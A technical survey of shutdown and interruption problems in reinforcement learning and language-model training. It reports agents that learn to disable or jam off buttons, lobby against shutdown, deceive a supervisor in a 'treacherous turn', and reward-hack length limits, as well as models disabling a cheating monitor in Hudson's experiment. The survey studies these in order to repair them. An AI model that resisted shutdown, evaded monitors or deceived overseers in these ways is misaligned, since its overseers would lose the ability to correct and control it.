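| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa started with the honest policy because of how the software broke ties, then switched to policies that earned less. Standard Sarsa learned that the supervisor would abort its work in reality, so it moved to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training than the others, but it found the policy that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until it can safely stop.

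The agents that ignored the supervisor make the flaw easy to see, but they are harmless only while the supervisor is present. The Q-learning agent's policy is easier to catch than the deceptive one but no better, because without the supervisor it would exploit the flaw and average 2.8, slightly more than the evolution strategy.

Another test shows how much an agent can lose by ignoring interference. The agent chooses among three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1, but the environment tends to carry out the actions that the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action, so the environment almost always carried out one of the other two. These algorithms averaged −0.46, whereas choosing at random would have averaged 0. The evolution strategy earned 0.55 by mostly choosing the worst action. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, split its choices almost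 evenly between the two better actions and did worst, at −0.54. Langlois and Everitt note that REINFORCE behaves unlike any of the other algorithms and leave an exact account of its behaviour to future work.

### Passing both tests

A single learner could in principle leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky if the designer chose which action to record for each kind of disturbance, as with the slipping motor. A Q-learner could record the executed move when the environment interrupts it in the corridor, and the intended move after it drinks the whisky. It would then learn that "walk towards the gold" usually fails after drinking, and would take the longer way round. This follows from Langlois and Everitt's theory, but they did not test such a learner.

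In a gridworld, the designer knows that there are exactly two disturbances. A real robot would need a signal that shows, at each step, whether a person or a fault changed its movement. Some events are hard to classify. If a person grabs a robot's arm because a worn joint has made it swing wildly, the change in movement is both an interruption and a symptom of damage.

Mistakes in this classification have unequal consequences. If an engineer treats a fault as an interruption, the robot will be careless about that fault. If the engineer treats a safeguard, such as a device that slows the robot near people, as a fault, the robot will learn to avoid or disable it.

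### What neural networks add

Off-policy learning with a neural network can become unstable because each update shifts many estimates at once. The risk is greatest when the learner builds its targets from its own estimates and its data doesn't match the policy it is evaluating. Interruptions help create that mismatch.

A standard textbook example, with interruptions added, shows how the estimates can grow without limit. Suppose a learner with a single weight w estimates the value of a first state as w and that of a second state as 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for moving from the first state to the second is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is above the current estimate of w. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update multiplies w by 1.08.

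Normally the agent then acts in the second state and the episode ends. The target for that step is 0, and the update multiplies w by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth. But when someone interrupts the agent in the second state, the learner records a different action, which has its own weight, so w isn't corrected. If people interrupt more than about 85% of the trips, w grows without limit. After a hundred trips that all end in an interruption, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. A table-based learner with the same data would also estimate the first state's value wrongly, but its error would stay bounded.

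Leike and colleagues gave both agents a discount factor of 0.99 to keep their estimates from diverging, although the returns on the boards are undiscounted. They reported instability only in A2C, the on-policy learner. Both agents needed a good deal of tuning before they maximised even the visible reward, despite the tiny boards.

Interruptions also change the data the agent learns from. On the direct route, an interrupted episode lasts 100 steps, at least 93 of them spent in the corridor cell, while an uninterrupted episode lasts 8. Once the agent always takes the direct route, more than 85% of its experience is standing still in one cell. Rainbow keeps only its latest 10,000 steps for training, which would leave room for fewer than a hundred successful trips. It can cope with this on a small board, partly because it trains more often on steps that it predicted badly. On a larger task, a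 long interruption could displace most of the stored steps the agent needs.

An interruption can affect a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, even if the network has stopped learning, because its memory fills with events that its own actions did not cause. To test this, Conrad and colleagues run each flight of their simulated drone twice from the same starting conditions, once without interference and once with a takeover that lasts 10 or 20 steps. Any difference between the two flights must come from the takeover.

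A takeover also changes the drone's position, so Conrad and colleagues added a third flight to separate the effect of position from that of memory. This flight follows the path of the undisturbed flight, but at the point where control returns to the network, they insert the memory from the interrupted flight. If the drone then flies badly, the memory is the cause, because the position is the same as in the undisturbed flight. They also compare simple remedies such as freezing or hiding the network's observations during the takeover, each with and without a memory reset afterwards. These tests concern how well the drone recovers from an interruption, not whether it learns to avoid one.

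### The same grids with language models

The newest results on the two grids come from language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) showed four models the grids as text. They told the models which moves they could make but nothing about the goal or the rewards, and stopped each episode after 50 steps.

| Model | Hidden score, off switch | Observed reward, off switch | Reward, whisky and gold |
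|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.27 | −1.64 | 44.17 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.41 | −8.92 | 45.06 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.77 | −33.36 | 47.87 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.92 | −46.55 | 43.81 |

Çağatan and Zhao read Qwen3-235B-Thinking's reasoning and found that it mistook the interruption cell, marked I on the board, for an object to collect. It walked into the cell on purpose, and when the environment held it there, it concluded that it had picked the object up. Its hidden score is close to the maximum of 42, so judged by score alone it looks almost perfectly interruptible.

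Low scores are just as hard to interpret. An agent that never reaches the goal in 50 steps has a return of −50, so GPT-4.1-mini mostly failed to reach the goal. Its score is weak evidence of how it would treat an off switch that it understood.

In the whisky environment, an agent that walks around the flask can earn at most 44, but GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87. It must have drunk the whisky in many episodes and still reached the gold quickly, which would be very unlikely if drinking it had made 90% of its later moves random. The whisky may not have impaired the language models as it impaired Rainbow.

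These scores do not replicate the 2017 and 2021 results, because the models did not learn from the interruptions. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on four other boards from the set.

### The cart-pole tests

Two informal notebooks by Richard Möhn are sometimes cited as evidence that Q-learning learns to avoid interruptions, but he later marked one of them, *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* (2017), as outdated because its conclusions did not seem to hold up after corrections. In that notebook, he trained both algorithms to balance a pole on a moving cart and interrupted them whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. He first reported that interruptions made both learners spend much more time on the left, but in some runs the shift went the other way.

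In a revised notebook, Möhn used ten times as much data. The cart's average position was further left with interruptions than without, by 0.06 units for Sarsa and 0.09 for Q-learning. Both shifts are small compared with the spread of positions within each condition, about 0.4 to 0.5. He wrote that he had "more questions than answers" and listed his own programming errors among the possible explanations.

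Even a clear shift would not have contradicted Orseau and Armstrong, because Möhn's interruptions ended the episode instead of replacing an action. The learner therefore lost all the reward it could still have earned, and changing which action is recorded cannot restore it.

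## Shutdowns that end the episode

Möhn's cart-pole runs ended whenever the cart crossed a line, and many real shutdowns also end the run. The warehouse robot can earn rewards again on the next step after people carry it in from the rain, but if they switch it off, it earns nothing more in that run.

The bias arises only if the robot runs again, either after a restart or as part of training over many runs, and its data include the runs that people cut short. Suppose people switch the robot off on half of its trips, as soon as it meets rain. The last line of such a run reads "went outside, earned 0, end". Learning software treats every reward after the end of an episode as zero, so the target for going out is 0 instead of 4.74.

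That target contains no next action. Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa differ only in which next action they look up, so here they all learn the same values. Going out is worth half of 0.9 × 4.60, or 2.07, and sorting is worth 4.00. Shutdowns on just over 3% of trips are enough to keep the robot indoors, whereas under Sarsa it took rescues on more than 16%. If the robot can jam its button in one step, it will do so under all three rules, because jamming is still worth 4.26. Under Q-learning, the robot did not jam the button when people only carried it in.

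An engineer could try to turn the shutdown back into a forced action by logging one more step, in which the robot is outside and the executed action is "switch off". That action would have its own entry, worth 0, and Q-learning would pass over it when looking for the highest entry. Sarsa would count it, and so would a method that adds up the rewards of whole runs. An ordinary record has no such step, because the run stops at the shutdown.

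A future value of zero can also lead an agent to seek shutdown. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the warehouse, the robot's choices without interruptions stay the same, since fetching is now worth −5.26 and sorting −6.00. But a shutdown is still followed by 0, which is higher than both. Going out every time, with a 50% chance of a shutdown on each trip, is worth −1.68. Pressing its own button in one step would be worth −1. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a similar agent from a 2016 paper by Martin and colleagues. That agent's rewards are all negative until it shuts down, when they become 0, so it shuts down as soon as it can. Whether an agent avoids or seeks shutdown can therefore depend on where the designers set zero on the reward scale, a choice that makes no difference in a task that never ends.

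### Estimating the rest of the run

The cheapest repair fills in the missing future with the learner's own estimate. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for time limits. Researchers often reset a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps so that it meets a wider range of situations. The clock is then not part of the task, but a learner that treats a timeout as a real ending learns that nothing of value lies beyond it. Pardo and colleagues therefore use two targets:

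- r, if the environment itself ended the episode, for example because the robot fell over
- r + γ × the estimated value of s′, in every other case, including a timeout

When a trip in the warehouse ends in a shutdown, the target for going out is now 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, which leaves the entry for going out unchanged. Q-learning computed the same target when people carried the robot in.

Pardo and colleagues' simplest test was a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move cost 1, and each run lasted at most three steps. A Q-learner that treated timeouts as endings always headed for the nearer goal, but with the repair it always headed for the goal worth 50. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, in runs of only 200 steps. With the repair, it learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

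The repair also helped learners that store their experience and train on it repeatedly. On another grid, a Q-learner of this kind performed much worse when it could store more experience. How often the agent reaches the time limit changes with its behaviour, so old records don't reflect where its runs end now. Once the learner stopped treating timeouts as endings, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference.

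Pardo and colleagues consider the method valid for any early ending that the environment did not cause, but they tested it only on time limits. A time limit cuts runs off at arbitrary points, so other runs usually pass through the same state and continue. Shutdowns are harder because people switch a robot off in particular situations. If they do it every time it rains, the robot with the rain sensor has only the starting value in its table to estimate the rest of the run, as it did when it obeyed every forced action. With a starting value of 0, going out is worth 2.07 again. For the method to work, some runs have to continue past the point where people would have stopped them.

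The learner also needs correct labels for what ended each run. If engineers label a fall as an outside interruption, the robot learns that falling carries no penalty. The bias returns if they label a shutdown as a fall.

Another experiment by Pardo and colleagues shows what an agent may do if it knows when a run will end and expects no reward afterward. They gave the hopping robot a clock and made the time limit part of its task. It learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because the fall came too late to reduce its reward. A warehouse robot that expected a shutdown at 2 am could have the same reason to leave boxes in the doorway at 1:59.

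### Continuing in simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose continuing the run in a simulation. When someone presses the button, the software disconnects the agent from the robot's body and connects it to a simulated version of the same place and task. The agent keeps acting, earning reward and learning there while a person steers the real robot to safety.

Returning the agent to the real robot is the difficult part, because the person may have left the robot far from its work. An agent that returned at once would lose reward while driving the robot back. Riedl and Harrison therefore make a copy of the agent. The copy drives the robot with a frozen policy and learns nothing, while the original stays in the simulation. When the copy reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has observed, the software deletes the copy and returns the original to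 the robot.

The test used Q-learning on a small grid, where the agent gained 10 points for each step in one cell and lost 1 point for each step in any other. A simulated person pressed the button about 50 times in each run of 1,000 steps, and each press moved the agent away from the 10-point cell. The agent could walk to the button and disable it.

| Condition | Total reward | Disables the button? |
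|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9,967 | No |
| Presses begin only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Presses during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Presses during training, with simulation and delayed return | 9,967 | No |
| Presses during training, with simulation and immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The agent lost only 22 points by disabling the button, because it spent two steps away from the cell that gives reward. With the simulation and the delayed return, it gained nothing by disabling the button. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for the other cells, the version with immediate return learned to disable it every time, but the version with delayed return still left it alone.

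The robot cannot have earned all 9,967 points in the fourth row. The total seems to include 10 points for each of the 263 steps it spent under remote control or walking back. Without that credit, it would have earned about 7,070. The loss does not show up in the rewards the learner receives in the simulation, but the robot's owner still bears it.

Simulated continuation has an advantage over estimating the rest of the run because it doesn't depend on estimates of value. It could in principle also repair an evolution strategy, which only adds up rewards. But it needs a simulator that the agent cannot tell from the real world. The agent could learn to avoid the button if the task were harder in simulation, or to press it if the task were easier. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that the method works in general and give no guarantee for an agent that can inspect its own code and find the switch.

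### Paying for the loss

Armstrong's method, which he named utility indifference in a 2010 report, leaves the shutdown as it is and pays the agent for what it loses. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the payment for an agent that pursues a reward R up to some moment and another reward R′ afterwards:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

V\*(R) is the most reward the agent could expect to receive under R if it carried on from that moment. V(R′) is the reward it will receive under R′. The first term replaces the reward the agent loses through the change, and the second cancels the reward it gains, so its total is V\*(R) whether or not the change happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ after it.

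When people switch the robot off outside, carrying on would have been worth 5.26 and being off is worth 0, so the compensating reward is 5.26. If the robot instead earned 0.1 a step for standing still after the button press, standing still would be worth 1.00 and the compensating reward would be 4.26. In either case, going out is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, which is more than the 4.26 the robot would get by jamming the button.

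Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example that shows what the second term does. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink. Later in the evening, it earns a reward for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Without a correction, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per visitor on average instead of about 0.50. A correction between the two jobs subtracts the expected income from drinks, so the robot goes back to judging ages.

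The compensation has to be about right. Suppose shutdowns happen only outside, and the robot needs one step to jam the button or to press it itself. The robot jams the button if the compensation is below about 4.64 (12% too little) and presses it if the compensation is above about 7.66 (46% too much). These margins are specific to this warehouse, and a real designer would not know the margins in advance. Riedl and Harrison rejected compensation partly because the right amount is hard to compute.

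Even an exact compensating reward only makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, so a small side benefit can determine whether the agent allows or avoids being shut down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives the example of an AI system that finds another use for the resources in its shutdown button and will dismantle the button for the slightest gain. The paper attributes this weakness to a naive version of the method, in which the compensation equals the reward the agent expected once it had reached the state with the button. It suggests compensating the agent with the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether.

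The payment itself could also be removed. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting this correction from its own code. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V(R′), so that the agent loses a little if the correction disappears.

Soares and his colleagues raised related objections in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. According to Holtman's summary in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), they proved that the designs they considered don't ensure that any new agents the agent builds will also obey shutdown commands. They also found that the agent had no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes part of the second result to their model, in which the reward function lies outside the world. Nothing can damage such a function, so the agent has no reason to protect it.

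### Holtman's car factory

Holtman made the reward function part of the environment, where the agent or anything else could change it, and tested this setup in a simulated car factory. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Petrol cars earn 2 each until people press a button, and −2 each afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1 each. By default, people press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can build one fewer car and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

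Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to lobby. With enough power, it kept people from pressing the button throughout the factory's 25-step life. Holtman could remove the incentive by setting the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2, which makes the periods before and after the press equally profitable. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

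His correction has the agent compute a compensating reward. When people press the button, the agent receives the value of continuing under the old reward minus the value of acting under the new one. If the factory ran forever with γ = 0.9, those values would be 200 and 100, so the agent would receive 100. With this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, then electric cars, and never lobbied, whatever its lobbying power.

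Because the agent judges the future by its current reward function, it also has an incentive to protect that function, including the part that applies after the press. In the simulation, it refused changes that would have altered its later behaviour. This answers part of the 2015 objection, but a large enough offer can overcome the incentive. When Holtman offered the agent extra petrol cars for deleting its correction, it refused four cars and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number needed to about 5,000. He warns that such a penalty could lead an agent to devote heavy resources to protection against meteorites, or to give in to implausible threats.

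The corrected agent still invests as if nobody will press the button, even though it can predict the exact step when they will. In one run, it gave up the sixth step's production to build a better petrol line, and people pressed the button before it had used the line once. In another, it could have prevented a later failure of its electric production by building one fewer car, but it didn't. After the press, it made electric cars for three steps and then produced nothing.

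To stop the agent from neglecting electric production, Holtman added another term, a large penalty in any situation where an agent with the new reward could not earn a small minimum. The agent then gave up the one car. The term also made the agent choose a stoppable subordinate over an unstoppable one when it built a second petrol line. Previously, it had been indifferent between the two. The agent still wastes investment on petrol production, which Holtman counts among the drawbacks of corrigibility.

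The correction doesn't protect the button if the agent gains by disabling it. In the simulation, the agent left the button alone when tampering reduced that step's output by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when tampering increased output by 1%. Engineers therefore have to ensure that the agent loses by tampering. Holtman suggests that the agent should need a regular signed message from a control centre to continue as before, so that people can stop it by no longer sending messages.

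Holtman's proof of corrigibility assumes that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact, that the reward for an outcome doesn't depend on which function the agent holds, and that the rest of the world doesn't react to that function either. Without the last assumption, the agent would have an incentive to build a device that sabotages any agent holding the new reward. The device would not harm the agent while it still holds the combined function. But it would lower the value that the correction subtracts, and so increase the reward that the correction gives the agent. Holtman offers a more complex correction that avoids this. His simulated agent predicts its world perfectly from the start, so the experiments don't show how large the errors would be for an agent that has to learn these values.

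### Rewarding a prediction

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson changes the reward so that the agent loses none of it by being shut down. Hudson first lets the agent refuse a shutdown, or any other update to its goal, without losing reward. Every action then comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. Since refusing loses no reward, the agent has no reason to use a step to jam the shutdown button.

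The agent next predicts the return each action would earn under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. Its reward for choosing an action is that prediction, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts updates. It receives this reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out. Its discount factor is zero, so it gives later rewards no weight.

With a bonus of 0.1, the warehouse robot would face these rewards when it is inside:

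| Action | Reward if it refuses updates | Reward if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Go out | 4.74 | 4.84 |
| Sort | 4.66 | 4.76 |
| Jam the button | 4.26 | 4.36 |

It goes out and lets people switch it off. The shutdown costs it nothing, because it has already received the reward for going out.

Hudson proves that the transformed agent has the same expected return under the original goal as the original agent until someone first sends an update. The theorem doesn't cover what happens after that. The proof assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal. If people treated a cooperative agent better, that assumption would fail, probably to the agent's advantage. Hudson also proves that if the agent's goal survived every update, no other corrigible goal would yield more of the original reward.

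The transformation shares a weakness with compensation. It discourages the agent from giving up reward to prevent a shutdown, but the agent is indifferent to preventing one when doing so loses no reward. If the quickest way to do the job also prevents a shutdown, the agent will take it. Hudson acknowledges both problems.

The agent also has to predict what would happen if it refused a shutdown, and it can learn this only by refusing. Hudson suggests that during training the agent should sometimes refuse even when it has chosen to accept. People would again have to tolerate some disobedience while the agent learns.

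His first experiment extended the off-switch grid. On the way to the goal, the agent had to cross two cells, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One shutdown was an authorised signal that the agent could refuse, the other was unauthorised, and each had its own disabling button. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the unauthorised one. In the two settings where the authorised signal was active, the transformed agents accepted it in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs, about as often as a 90% chance allows. Ordinary agents and agents rewarded for accepting did so in fewer than 10%. Agents that could not refuse the authorised signal instead learned to disable it, in 63% and 80% of runs.

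In a second grid, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that made them stop picking unripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of the updates, while transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98%. Giving agents a large reward for accepting worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, with 96% of updates accepted, but they accepted only 74% where fruit was scarce.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, by changing their instructions instead of training them. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the cheating. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told to pass the tests without being caught, and 1% of the time when told to act as though they would disable it but not to do so. This is weak evidence for the transformation, because the second instruction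 forbids the behaviour being measured. Hudson did not test a plain order to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked as well.

### Neutrality between short and long runs

The other repairs are meant to ensure that the agent loses nothing when it is shut down. Elliott Thornley proposes training an agent to have no preference about how long its run lasts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes this condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST agent may prefer one ten-step run to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run.

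*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds. The agents could also step on a button that made the game longer. The researchers measured each agent's usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most that any policy could collect on average in the same number of steps. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible game length.

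Their training reward is the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, or DReST. A simplified rule with invented numbers shows how discounting repeated lengths can produce neutrality. Suppose an agent plays four games, chooses whether each is short or long, and earns 1 for collecting every coin available in a game of that length. Each time it repeats a length, the reward for that length falls by a tenth. An agent that always chooses the long game earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. An agent that chooses between short and long with even odds earns 3.71 on average. If the agent cannot remember earlier games, random choice is the best it can do, and it still earns the most by collecting every coin.

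Agents trained with DReST reached near-optimal usefulness and neutrality in the gridworlds, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. But a perfectly neutral agent still steps on the button in about half of its games. The test therefore shows that the agent doesn't favour longer games, not that it obeys. The hope is that an agent with no preference for a longer run won't give anything up to get one.

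The usefulness score also leaves out part of the loss in performance. Suppose a short game has 4 coins and a long one has 10. An agent that plays each length half the time and collects every coin gets perfect scores for usefulness and neutrality, but it averages 7 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect 10.

Hudson likewise objects that the approach can reduce performance. He also argues that it falls short of corrigibility, because the agent treats surviving a shutdown command as certain even when the chance is very small. The agent does this because it compares runs only with others of the same length. When it weighs plans for a long run, it assumes the run will be long, even if that could happen only because the shutdown failed.

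### What each repair does to performance

The two measures of performance from the start of this report differ even more when a shutdown ends the run. If people switch the robot off on half of its trips, a robot that keeps fetching has a return of only 0.76, compared with 4.00 for one that sorts. When people only carried the robot in, fetching returned 2.37. These figures exclude compensation, simulated reward and predicted reward, because they don't correspond to any boxes.

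| Repair | Uninterrupted performance | Performance under interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the rest of the run | Unbiased if enough runs continue past the cut | 0.76 in the warehouse |
| Simulated continuation | The maximum in one small grid, with no proof | About 7,070 of a possible 9,967 in that grid |
| Compensation, including Holtman's version | Optimal before the press, if the predicted values are right | 0.76 in the warehouse, and investments that ignore the press |
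| Corrigibility transformation | Equal to the original goal's until the first update | 0.76 in the warehouse, with no guarantee after an update |
| DReST | Near the maximum for each length, but the agent doesn't favour the longer runs that earn more | Near the maximum for whatever length the run has |

Estimating the reward that the rest of the run would have earned is probably the best choice for an engineer who resets or stops an ordinary learner during training. It changes one line of the update, and Pardo and colleagues showed that it works with neural networks on tasks much larger than a gridworld. But it corrects only what the learner learns from runs that people cut short. An agent that plans with a model of its own shutdown can still predict that the rewards will stop, so it needs a change to its goal, such as compensation or Hudson's transformation. The evidence for those changes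 comes from proofs with strong assumptions and from very small simulations.

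## Policy-gradient training and language models

Q-learning and Sarsa estimate how much each action is worth, and the agent picks the best one. Policy-gradient methods, which developers widely use to train language models, instead adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether designers could easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. They cited two works as examples of these methods, including Ronald Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method.

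### Two choices in the warehouse

Policy-gradient training repeats three steps. The agent acts, the trainer scores what happened, and the learning rule changes the probability of each action the agent took. The probability rises if the score was above a baseline, usually the average score, and falls if it was below.

Suppose a run in the warehouse lasts two steps, without discounting. The robot either sorts twice, for a total of 0.8, or goes out and carries in a box, for a total of 1. On half of its trips it rains and people make it come in empty-handed, for a total of 0. A single number x controls the first choice, and the robot goes out with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). After each run, the rule is

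x ← x + α × (return − baseline) × g

where g is 1 − p if the robot went out and −p if it sorted. With x = 0, the robot goes out half the time. If α is 1 and the baseline is 0.8, one dry trip raises that probability from 50% to 52.5%, and one rainy trip lowers it to 40%. Sorting leaves it unchanged. Over many runs, the robot learns to stay in.

Leaving the interrupted step out of the update doesn't remove the bias, because the earlier choice to go out still has a return of 0 when the robot comes in empty-handed. The trainer must also cut off the return at the interruption and estimate the rest, as Pardo and colleagues did for time limits. If the estimate comes from only dry trips, going out is worth 1 and the robot learns to fetch. If it comes from all trips, each rainy trip counts as 0.5, so going out averages 0.75 and the robot stays in.

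Training can also distort the second choice, between carrying a box and coming in without one. Suppose coming in empty-handed earns 0.1, the baseline is 0, and the trainer treats the imposed action as the robot's own. Every rainy trip makes coming in empty-handed a little more likely, and the robot ends up choosing it on one in nine uninterrupted trips. If the baseline is the average return, rainy trips make it less likely, because 0.1 is below average. Recording the intended action instead adds only noise to the training of this choice, because people interrupt the robot whatever it meant to do.

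A trainer could also drop the rainy trips. The outcome then depends on whether their zeros still count in the average used as the baseline.

| Treatment of a rainy trip | What the robot learns |
|---|---|
| Scored 0 and used in the update | Always sorts |
| Left out of the update, but counted in the average | Goes out on two thirds of its runs |
| Left out of both | Always goes out |

In the second row, the zeros lower the average, so sorting looks better than average and becomes more likely. When x is two thirds, the average is 0.6, and dry trips and sorting runs are equally common. Dry trips then push x up by 0.4 × 1/3 and sorting runs push it down by 0.2 × 2/3, so the two cancel out.

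### From the theorem to PPO and GRPO

Langlois and Everitt's proof that reward maximisation adapts to interventions covers evolution strategies and other methods that use only a policy's total reward, but not policy gradients. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, did far worse than the evolution strategy in one of their tests, so we can't assume the result holds for policy gradients.

For the simplest policy gradient, a standard theorem shows that the average update points in the direction that most increases performance under interruption, provided that the log records the intended actions and the return includes all the rewards that followed. The agent therefore moves towards the int-optimal policy, although it may get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal. The theorem treats interruptions as part of the environment, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who inspects the policy itself.

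Language-model trainers use more elaborate versions. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes the two main ones. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict future reward, and scores each action by how much better the outcome was than predicted. It also limits the size of each update, so with the usual setting a word's probability can rise from 1% to only 1.2%.

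Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use the second model. The language model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer scores +1.73 and the others score −0.58. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets that answer's score.

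Both methods include the effects of interruptions by default. PPO learns its predictions from what happened, including any interruptions, and GRPO's reward covers the whole answer. Both should therefore favour behaviour that avoids interruptions that reduce reward, but this is an inference, and the limits on updates and the division by the standard deviation both depart from the theorem. A policy gradient also strengthens only behaviour that the model tries, so a model that never tries to avoid an interruption can't learn to do so from its reward.

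### Answers cut off at a length limit

Trainers routinely stop a language model in mid-answer by limiting the answer's length. An answer that reaches the limit usually has no final result, so it gets no reward, like a robot that people switch off on its way to a box. The researchers who study these limits don't compare them with human interruptions. The parallel is imperfect because a length limit stops only long answers, always at the same point, and the model can avoid it only by writing less. Some trainers want shorter answers, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives zero reward to every answer above a set length for this reason.

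Models do learn to avoid the limit. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) splits the average reward on a question into two factors:

average reward = (chance that the answer finishes) × (accuracy of finished answers)

In the first stage of training, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of the answers. Over the first 100 updates, that share fell sharply and the average reward rose, but the accuracy of the finished answers dropped sharply. The model learned to finish in time before it learned to solve more problems. In *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of the answers at the start, and that share also fell during training.

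The Skywork researchers compared the same three treatments as in the warehouse table, using GRPO-style scores on a 7-billion-parameter model. When they excluded cut-off answers from both the update and the average, the finished answers became more accurate, but more and more answers hit the limit and overall accuracy fell. The researchers wrote that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking". Scoring cut-off answers as failures reduced their number, and excluding them from the update but not the average had an intermediate effect. The three treatments rank in the same order in the warehouse calculation.

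This experiment also comes close to measuring performance both with and without interruption. Accuracy at the 8,000-token limit measures performance under interruption, and accuracy at 32,000 tokens, a limit that answers rarely reach, roughly measures uninterrupted performance. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, all three versions had the same accuracy at 32,000 tokens, so counting cut-off answers as failures did not visibly harm uninterrupted performance. In the main training run, doing so also shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy at the longer limit.

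The results in *DAPO* point the other way. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and added one change at a time.

| Training method, each row adding to the one above | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with cut-off answers penalised | 30% |
| Cut-off answers left out of the update | 36% |
| More room for unlikely tokens to gain probability | 38% |
| Gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
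| Two further changes | 50% |

The gradual penalty grows evenly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The researchers argue that a flat penalty can punish sound reasoning for being long, which gives the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. Their table supports dropping cut-off answers, but the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were made. The contest also has only 30 problems, so six percentage points is about two problems.

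Later experiments suggest that the benefit of dropping cut-off answers from training depends on why they exceed the length limit. A short limit stops many answers that were going well, and penalizing them discourages sound reasoning. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), dropping cut-off answers helped at short limits, but the model did better with them included in the last stage, at 32,000 tokens. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with a clear benefit at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000.

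When the length limit is generous, answers that exceed it are more often stuck in a loop. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) found no benefit from dropping these answers, and the share of overlong answers rose. The paper suggested that many of them may have been repeating themselves, and it went back to a negative reward. In one arithmetic-puzzle test in *VL Norm* (2025), dropping cut-off answers led to the longest answers and the gradual penalty to the shortest, but neither was effective. The length limit doesn't fully explain when dropping answers helps, since the Skywork model gained nothing from it even with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

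A trainer can also choose which cut-off answers to exempt from a penalty. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a rule for coding models that removes from the update only a set share of the cut-off answers that were not incorrect and did not repeat themselves. Removing a larger share brought the model to its first peak sooner, but that peak was lower.

Dropping answers also harms training if the limit stops most of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which most of each batch was discarded this way. Too few answers to each question remained for GRPO to compare, and the reward stopped improving. Raising the limit fixed the problem. A human supervisor who stopped an agent on most of its runs could likewise leave too little data for training.

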